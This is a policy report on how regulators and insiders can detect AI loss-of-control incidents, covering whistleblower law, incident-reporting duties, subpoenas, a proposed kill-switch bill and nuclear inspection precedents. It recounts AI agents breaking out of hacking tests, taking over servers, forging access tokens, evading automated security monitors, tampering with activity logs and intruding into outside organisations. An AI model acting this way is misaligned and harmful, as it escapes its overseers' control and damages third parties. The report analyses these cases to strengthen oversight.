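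A missing statement is informative only if people expected one. METR let companies leave its early 2026 assessment silently at any time before they approved non-public information for the report. Four companies appeared in it. If a fifth had joined and then pulled out because METR had found something alarming, the public would have seen the same four names. Companies might have refused to take part without that right, and METR says its need for good working relationships influenced the design. Announcing the participants at the start and later naming any that left, without saying why, would restore most of the signal. The published report already does part of this for the next round, because outsiders will know to ask why if Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI is missing from a later report.

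## Hearing from insiders

When a company drops out of a published assessment or stops issuing a statement, outsiders can only ask why, but an employee may already know. Staff can also report facts that no outside instrument records, such as whether anyone approved a particular run of agents, what the people on call thought an alert meant, who decided to let a test continue, and how much senior managers knew at the time.

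### Who inside would know first

Insiders can tell a regulator about problems that the developer's management hasn't heard of, because executives are seldom the first to know. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage, for example, didn't know about the message board that one of their teams had seen in May. On-call security staff see the alerts, researchers who run tests read the transcripts, and engineers who maintain servers notice strange traffic. Lawyers, press officers and accountants usually get involved only after a manager has decided that there is an incident.

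Some of the people best placed to notice a loss of control are employed by other organisations. Irregular ran the tests in which models from Anthropic and Meta attacked real organisations, CrowdStrike helped OpenAI investigate in July, and a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic. Several whistleblower laws do not protect people in these positions.

### Whom to tell, and who has protection

An employee's legal protection depends on whom they report to. The table shows the main routes in late 2026.

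| Route | Who has protection | What the person must believe | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for a catastrophic danger | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause for a report to managers or authorities; good faith for the anonymous internal channel | Contractors, and staff outside risk roles |
| California, for a violation of SB 53 | All employees | Reasonable cause | Contractors, and staff whose contracts fall under another state's law |
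| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Everyone, though the state's general labour law still applies |
| EU reporting tool and Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others who learned of the matter through work | Reasonable grounds to think the information true | People whose information concerns no breach of EU law and, in practice, many staff outside the EU |
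| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former staff, if it passes | Depends on the final text | Everyone for now |
| Complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | People who report a possible breach of securities law | A reasonable belief | People whose concern is only safety, and staff of unlisted companies who tell only their managers |

The whistleblower rules in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. The legal research institute LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that any employee can safely report a violation of the law. If the danger breaks no law, only "covered employees", those responsible for addressing serious risks, are protected. LawAI thinks it is unclear who belongs to that group.

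The danger also has to be a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A covered employee needs "reasonable cause" to believe the danger exists, meaning facts that would persuade a sensible person. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig would prefer the lower standard of good faith for every report, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

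Covered employees need only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide. The developer must send anyone who uses it a monthly update, according to the legal text on FindLaw. Directors and officers must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any director or officer accused in a report.

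Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy supported an early draft of SB 53. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, she complains that lawmakers narrowed it to certain staff and certain threats. "Illusion" is too strong, since every employee can report a violation. But the limit on covered employees is badly suited to detecting a loss of control. In July, a server failure led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken over the server, and the engineers who repair servers may have no formal role in managing catastrophic risk.

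New York nearly had a wider law. The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, had a section that protected employees and also covered contractors and subcontractors, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Employees punished for reporting could have asked a court for a quick order against their employer, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed the section, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

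The loss is smaller than it looks, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees and individual contractors in any industry who report a suspected violation or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens fewer than 50 people. An engineer who reports a worrying event short of catastrophe may therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

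In the European Union, the office that enforces the AI Act accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to an AI provider. Users can attach documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Members of the public can use a separate complaints form, which requires a name. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

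The EU process is orderly but slow. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office has seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen to decide whether it can handle the case, and three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional cases. If someone at OpenAI had reported the agents' message board on 26 May, feedback would have been due around 26 August, the day OpenAI published its own technical report. California's monthly update would have arrived in late June. Both timetables allow people to act within days but don't require it.

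Employees who think a company has misled investors can report it to the SEC. If the SEC collects more than $1 million in penalties in a case, it can pay the informant 10–30% of that money. Anonymous informants who want a reward have to file through a lawyer. These rules also cover fraud in private share sales, so OpenAI's staff could use them before the company was listed. But a report that agents have escaped is outside the SEC's job unless there is some sign that the company misled investors about it.

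### An alert closed without action

In a hypothetical case, an engineer maintains test servers at a large developer in San Francisco. She sees an alert that an agent taking a hacking test has opened an account with an outside storage service and uploaded a list of passwords. Twenty minutes later, a colleague closes the alert with the note "expected, hacking test", and the test continues. As far as she knows, nobody has been harmed.

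If those are all the facts, SB 53 gives her little protection. She may not count as a covered employee, and one list of passwords is very unlikely to endanger 50 people or a billion dollars' worth of property. It also isn't clearly a critical safety incident, which developers have to report to the state. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, a loss of control meets that definition only if it causes "death or bodily injury", so the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have counted on that ground.

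One more fact can change her position:

| Additional fact | Effect under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The developer's published safety framework promises to halt a test after such an alert | Large developers have to follow their frameworks, so any employee can report the broken promise as a violation |
| The agent altered logs to hide the upload | This may be a critical safety incident without any injury, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the test wasn't designed to provoke such deception |
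| The passwords open the controls of a city's water supply | A covered employee may have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic danger before any harm occurs |
| The agent uses the passwords and somebody is injured | The event is a critical safety incident, and any employee can report the developer for keeping it from the state |

An insider's best first step is to read the company's framework. Proving that the company has broken a promise in it is much easier than proving that a catastrophe might happen, and reporting a broken promise protects insiders whatever their job title.

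Other laws leave similar gaps. California also protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws, and breaking into somebody's account is a crime. But computer crime laws generally require a person to have acted intentionally, and here an agent acted while her colleague misread the alert. The EU tool would probably accept her report, since the AIWI guide to the tool says the AI Office also invites information about activities that could endanger health or public trust. It is doubtful that EU law would protect her, because she works in California and the agent may be running on an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed.

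The closest fit is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill from six senators of both parties that has not become law. It would protect reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The engineer could argue that closing the alert was such a failure, even though nobody was hurt. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

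She can still tell the head of security the same day. Talking in person would be the quickest way to get the test stopped, and the safest if agents might be able to read staff email. If the response doesn't satisfy her, she can take it and the alert to the attorney general.

### Confidentiality agreements and evidence

Developers ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and employees may not know that the law limits these agreements. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company and put the shares they had already earned at risk. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the terms.

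The following month, current and former workers published an open letter asking AI companies to let them raise concerns publicly without retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). In July, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the agreements, alleging that the severance and nondisclosure terms were illegal (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). Senator Chuck Grassley then pressed the company for proof that it wasn't silencing staff, and later became the lead sponsor of the federal bill.

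US law now protects insiders who report carefully in several ways. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making protected reports. SEC rules forbid any company, listed or not, from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who contacts the SEC about a possible violation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

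These American protections don't cover a document handed to a journalist, but the EU Directive can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when the public faces imminent danger.

The engineer only needs to write down the alert's number, its time, the name of the machine, the wording of the note and who closed it. With those details a regulator can demand the original records and notice if an entry is missing. Copying passwords, source code or the model itself would add little to her report and would give the company a good reason to dismiss her.

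Companies' own policies matter because most people report internally first. OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns" policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit terms. An outsider can check whether such a policy covers contractors, offers a contact outside the employee's own chain of managers and mentions regulators. An outsider will find it harder to learn whether staff trust the policy, but yearly figures for the number of reports and the time taken to answer them would help. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers must notify staff of their rights in writing every year and obtain an acknowledgement, so a regulator could also ask for proof that staff know those rights.

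Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblowing seriously. They report that California's attorney general was hiring an AI expert. Without such an expert, an official who receives the engineer's note may not understand why a storage account matters.

An employee who isn't sure what an alert means can get help before reporting anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support organisation founded by Koch, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential material. The engineer could ask whether an agent in a hacking test should ever be able to open an outside account. A lawyer is still the better person to ask which law applies.

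### What happened to people who spoke

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, but they say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

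Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it hasn't said which information it says they mishandled, so outsiders can't judge between the accounts.

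SB 53 might not have helped even if the researchers had reported a danger. It protects reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside groups such as METR or Redwood Research. Yet independent researchers can often understand a technical warning better than officials can. A state could close this gap by approving a few outside evaluators to receive protected reports.

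Twenty members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 29 October asking it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions, including whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also complained that OpenAI's 31 August answer to an earlier letter from Congress didn't mention that two employees had warned executives about poorly monitored tests months before the attack. Those employees had used the normal internal route, and they said the company added no security measures as a result, according to the passage that Marcus reproduces.

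Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. He sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The lawsuit gives only his side of the dispute, and it concerns safeguards on the chatbot Grok rather than a loss of control. It also can't show how well SB 53 works, because Kim lost his job more than three months before the law's whistleblower rules took effect.

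Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and posted warnings on social media that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The speaker of the New York City Council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, then invited him to a hearing on 5 October, The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon reached far more people than a confidential report could, but a warning about the race to build powerful AI gives an investigator less to check than the number of a single closed alert.

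Such an alert could now be useful evidence in court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. An employee who saw someone close an alert could help show whether staff ignored it or misunderstood it.

### Secrets, mistakes and ignorance

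Developers object that whistleblowing exposes secrets, and some of them are dangerous. A report that explains exactly how an agent got out of its sandbox could help a criminal or another agent repeat the escape. This is a good reason to send reports to an authority with secure systems instead of posting them online, and to leave out technical steps the authority doesn't need. It doesn't justify forbidding reports altogether, because an employee can reveal that an agent got out and that nobody stopped it without revealing how it got out.

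Reports can also be wrong. The engineer may not know that another team had already blocked the storage account, and somebody with a grudge could invent an alert. Regulators can handle many false reports if each is quick to check. If nine in ten were mistaken and each took two days to check, finding one real case would take 20 days of work, which is little compared with investigating an attack afterwards. The law can also treat an honest mistake differently from a lie. EU countries must penalise people who knowingly report false information, but someone who had reasonable grounds to believe their report keeps their protection even if it turns out to be wrong.

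If agents can write from staff accounts or imitate employees, a regulator that accepts anonymous reports could also receive a convincing one that no person wrote, or a second message withdrawing a real one. Asking for details that can be checked against outside records helps, as does meeting the source in person, even if only their lawyer and the investigator learn who they are.

Protecting employees who report problems doesn't help when nobody at the company has noticed any. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that tests had an open internet connection, so their employees had nothing to report for months. But "nobody knew" often means that people each knew only part of the story. Before OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, different people there knew about the message board, the network scan and the captured server. A regulator who had heard about even two of these could have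 asked whether they were related.

A lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that a developer is in control. It is even weaker where staff fear for their jobs. The three researchers warned that their dismissal had made OpenAI's employees less willing to speak freely.

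## Using reporting laws and investigative powers

The law can require a company to disclose information even if its employees stay silent. A reporting duty requires a developer to tell an authority about certain incidents without being asked. An authority can also issue a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony. After the July attack, American authorities relied on subpoenas because the reporting duties covered very little of what had happened.

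### What a developer has to report

The table's California terms come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and its New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
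| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | "Without undue delay" |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

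The two states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Any one of four events is enough:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

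In SB 53's whistleblower rules, the high threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, applies only to the term "catastrophic risk". That term also requires the model to have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers seldom publish how many operations they used.

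California's Office of Emergency Services must also give members of the public a way to report incidents. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A report should include why the event qualifies and whether the model was in internal use. Hugging Face could not have provided either on 16 July, when it didn't know whose model had attacked it.

Outsiders will learn little from the reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report for the state legislature and governor, which the National Law Review expects the Office to publish. It will combine incidents and leave out names, so a reader might learn that there were three incidents but not which companies had them. New York's first report is due in 2028. Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic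 risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, but they give officials some information about models that the public has never heard of.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. A voluntary Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline for each type, from two days for disruption of infrastructure to fifteen for harm to property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model is five days.

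### Did OpenAI have to report the July attack?

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Booth wrote in TIME that the company was not legally compelled to disclose the incident. He explained that the California and New York laws apply only to incidents that risk harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. For New York there is a simpler reason, since the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) does not take effect until January 2027. For California, each part of the definition needs a separate check:

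| Part of the definition | Harm required | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | One death or injury | Nobody reported an injury |
| Catastrophic risk that comes true | Harm on the scale of the 50-person or $1 billion threshold | No reported injuries, and no known damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control | One death or injury | Control was lost, but nobody reported an injury |
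| Deception of the developer | None, but catastrophic risk must have materially increased | Arguable |

TIME's account of the threshold is inaccurate because a single injury is enough to meet two of the four parts, and the fourth requires no harm.

There is good evidence of deception. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent used a forged access token on 26 June to obtain administrator rights on the package server. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans, as Constantin reports. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. The law refers to subverting "controls or monitoring", which are often automatic. This weakens the objection OpenAI could make that fooling a server is ordinary hacking and that nobody at the company was deceived.

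The exclusion for evaluations offers OpenAI limited help, because it covers tests designed to make models deceive their developer, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. OpenAI itself calls the models' actions "unintended". Its lawyers could argue that some evasion was to be expected, because the company had switched off safeguards and told the models to pursue complex attacks. But that would show only that OpenAI might have predicted the behaviour, not that the test was designed to produce it.

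A materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest part to prove. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories without a person directing them. A similar attack on a hospital network or a power company could kill people. But these agents were looking for test solutions, and a court might decide that the attack revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument for not reporting, but TIME was too quick to treat the question as settled.

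An earlier incident at OpenAI may fit the fourth part better. A model deceived a monitoring tool, a security scanner, by disguising a login credential. This happened during internal use, not in a hacking test. The state would still have to show that the deception increased catastrophic risk.

If the July attack did qualify, the deadline depends on when OpenAI "discovered" it. If that was 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, a report was due by 4 August. If it was 5 July, when staff found an administrator-level break-in by agents, the report was due by 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended. New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from 5 July, would have passed on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

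In Europe, the main obstacle to applying the reporting duty is the question of which model was responsible. Constantin notes that the duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never did that with its internal prototype. But OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and that agents running on one model or the other executed code on the 41 servers. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, it would be hard to argue that the reporting duty didn't apply at all. Under the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI would have had to report by 25 July.

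### What the authorities did next

Fifteen state attorneys general made the first formal response. In a letter dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), they asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including anything about earlier intrusions and staff complaints. They demanded that the company not punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show the tests were under control. The letter was not a court order, but the attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face sanctions for losing evidence if a lawsuit followed.

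Requests like this take little effort and should go out early. If OpenAI deleted its logs after 90 days, as many organisations do, entries from 8 May, when an agent first tried to break into the package server, would have expired on 6 August. The letter would have arrived three days before that, but the first subpoena would have come too late to save those entries.

Alabama's attorney general announced that subpoena on 24 August. The investigation concerns whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests and is a useful model for other investigators:

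- It defines the attack by reference to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August, so later edits can't narrow the questions.
- It covers any other incident in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a computer or account, whether or not the public knew of it.
- It requires every version of each document, and for any destroyed document, who destroyed it, when and why.
- It obliges OpenAI to hand over relevant material that it finds later.

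Alabama has asked OpenAI to name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Those employees would be excellent witnesses, but the request could backfire because OpenAI has to compile the list and some of them may have expected their complaints to stay private.

Several states had already used such powers against OpenAI in June, when they subpoenaed the company over the safety of ChatGPT's users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) sees the Alabama case as a sign that states are leading the way.

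The federal government moved more slowly. On 30 September, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating the two companies. The FTC sent both of them subpoenas on 14 October. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios reported later in October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

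Alabama and the FTC could ask questions without showing that anyone had died or been injured. But they do need a link to consumers, and an internal test doesn't mislead a customer. That may be why the FTC asked for marketing material, since a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have could be deceiving its customers.

California went further in November by suing OpenAI over 80 alleged loss-of-control incidents. A lawsuit gives the state another way to obtain documents and question witnesses under oath, though OpenAI can contest each demand in court. In a late August article, Constantin mentioned no action by the EU's AI Office and wrote that America was "reaching for subpoenas instead".

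### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. A developer that received such an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data.

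The bill would also create a federal reporting duty, with a deadline of 15 days after the developer becomes aware of an incident. Four kinds of event would count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
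- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

These thresholds are much lower than California's, and only the second event requires any harm. But the bill covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters could not have had this case in mind.

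OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report. The government could answer that Hugging Face was not part of the test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would probably rely on that phrase. The intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models would raise the same problem. A better exclusion would cover only behaviour that stays within the systems the test's organisers have permission to use.

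The bill's investigative powers would be stronger than its reporting duty. The Secretary could subpoena documents, require testimony under oath, and fine a developer up to $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu argues that the government currently has to improvise. In June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order over cybersecurity fears, which led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline.

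In August Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill was still in committee later that month, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Like the federal whistleblower bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

### When the developer doesn't know, or lies

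A duty to report is useful only if the developer knows what has happened and is willing to say so. SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never discovers one does not break the rule. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption might well have covered a spokesperson who honestly denied that OpenAI was involved on 18 July.

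New York's rule partly addresses this problem. The 72-hour period begins once a developer has learned enough facts to form a reasonable belief, even if nobody has drawn the conclusion. That would put pressure on companies where one team knows about a message board and another knows about a network scan. The rule doesn't help when a company has no relevant facts.

California's fines are too small to deter a company determined to hide an incident. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes on average. But the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. Executives may worry more about lying under oath, which can send them to prison.

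Subpoenas can help even when the developer has made an honest mistake, as long as the authority asks for records instead of conclusions. Even on 18 July, a demand for every security alert from hacking tests since May would have revealed the alert of 27 June and the break-in of 5 July. Investigators could have compared those records with Hugging Face's evidence. An authority would have needed a reason to single out OpenAI, but it could have sent the same demand to each of the few developers with models that capable.

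If the developer's records may be false, investigators have to get evidence from somebody else. The FTC reportedly plans to send demands to other AI organisations too. Cloud companies, victims and Irregular hold records that a developer's agents can't easily change. An investigator who gets logs for the same month from a developer and its cloud provider can look for entries that appear in only one set. If the only records are on the developer's machines, somebody may have to inspect those machines in person.

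Subpoenas are slow, however. Alabama's came 34 days after OpenAI's announcement and the FTC's came 85 days after. Neither authority was likely to act before something became public. Subpoenas are better for finding out what happened, and whether there were other incidents, than for stopping an incident in progress.

### How serious should an incident have to be?

Both states considered broader duties before adopting the current ones. The original RAISE Act covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, said on X that this version would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, and he blamed lobbying by companies including OpenAI for the change. He is probably right that the original definition covered the attack, though OpenAI could have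 disputed whether the attack suggested that a model could cause critical harm. In California, late amendments added the condition that a loss of control must cause death or injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A California State Assembly committee noted that lawmakers had narrowed several definitions in response to opponents' concerns.

There are sensible reasons for a high threshold. Agents misbehave frequently in tests, often because researchers are trying to make them. If every case required a report, officials could receive thousands, and few agencies have the experts to read them. A developer that tested its models thoroughly would also look worse than one that barely tested them. Reports may describe unfixed security flaws, so each extra copy creates some risk. A death is also much easier to establish than a near miss, so companies can more easily tell when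 the law applies.

But a threshold based on deaths does little to help detection. If an AI system killed 50 people, the authorities would probably hear about the disaster before the developer's 15 days were up, even if they didn't know its cause. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold told TIME that under the current rules "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". The events of May, June and early July harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but they were the best warnings of what followed. Aviation authorities have collected reports of near misses for decades because near misses can warn of accidents. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

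A rule could avoid most of the flood of reports if it were based on where an agent went instead of how much damage it did. Developers would report whenever an agent got into a system that its task gave it no permission to use, or disabled or altered the records meant to monitor it. They would not have to report misbehaviour that stayed inside the sandbox. Anthropic's search of its transcripts found four serious intrusions into outside organisations, so the first part of this rule would have required only a handful of reports from the company. A small office could handle even the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit.

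A first report could be a single confidential page, due within 72 hours, and a developer that reported on time would not be fined for the incident itself. Regulators would receive some reports that turned out to be unimportant. Under this rule, they would also have had a reason to call OpenAI in the first week of July, when its staff found that agents had taken over a server.

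## Inspecting the developer

In the first week of July 2026, OpenAI's staff believed they had found a security hole and closed it. A regulator who called them would have learned that they believed this, but an inspector on site could have checked whether they were right. Inspectors can run a model themselves, read its reasoning, ask the person who closed an alert what they thought it meant, and compare the jobs running on the chips with the jobs that were approved. Satellite pictures and electricity meters reveal none of this. But how much inspectors learn depends on their terms of access, and the longest experience with such terms comes from nuclear weapons inspections.

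### North Korea's plutonium, 1992

Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise. A country starts by declaring its nuclear material. Inspectors then audit the material by measuring what is there and checking whether the amounts that a plant took in, produced and threw away add up. They want to know whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is as described, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out, which is much harder to check.

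On 4 May 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors collected samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle purified plutonium. Laboratories in the United States, Austria and elsewhere in Europe analysed the samples.

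The wipes revealed dates, as Albright (1994) explains in *North Korean Plutonium Production*. Plutonium-241, one of the forms in the mixture, slowly turns into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium already present, so the amount that has built up since then works like a clock. Half of any quantity of plutonium-241 decays in about 14.3 years, which gives:

americium atoms per 100 original atoms of plutonium-241 = 100 × (1 − 0.5^(years since separation ÷ 14.3))

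In 1992, a batch separated in 1991 would have contained about 5 such atoms, one from 1990 about 9 and one from 1989 about 14. The wipes indicated a separate operation in each of those years.

Other results didn't fit the declaration either. The share of plutonium-240 in the waste differed from the share in the finished plutonium, although both supposedly came from the same rods. The measurements also implied that the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea claimed and had therefore yielded more plutonium.

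North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove boxes. The IAEA could show that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium North Korea had left out. It might have been a few tens of grams from a research reactor or several kilograms from a larger one.

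IAEA inspectors needed samples from two suspected nuclear waste stores that North Korea hadn't declared. In September 1992 they had visited one, a building under military control, and seen a single storey. Older American satellite pictures showed two storeys, and somebody had since piled soil around the lower one. The inspectors asked to return, go under the floor and take samples. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the site was military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The IAEA formally requested access in February 1993. In March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

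The next year, inspectors lost another source of evidence while they were in the country. The IAEA wanted to choose a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the larger reactor, which would have shown how long the fuel had been there. North Korea unloaded the reactor very quickly and offered rods from the storage pond instead. The inspectors refused because nobody could tell any longer where in the reactor each rod had been. At the end of 1995, the IAEA still couldn't verify that the original declaration was complete, as Fischer (1997) records in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*.

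### Why inspectors missed Iraq's programme

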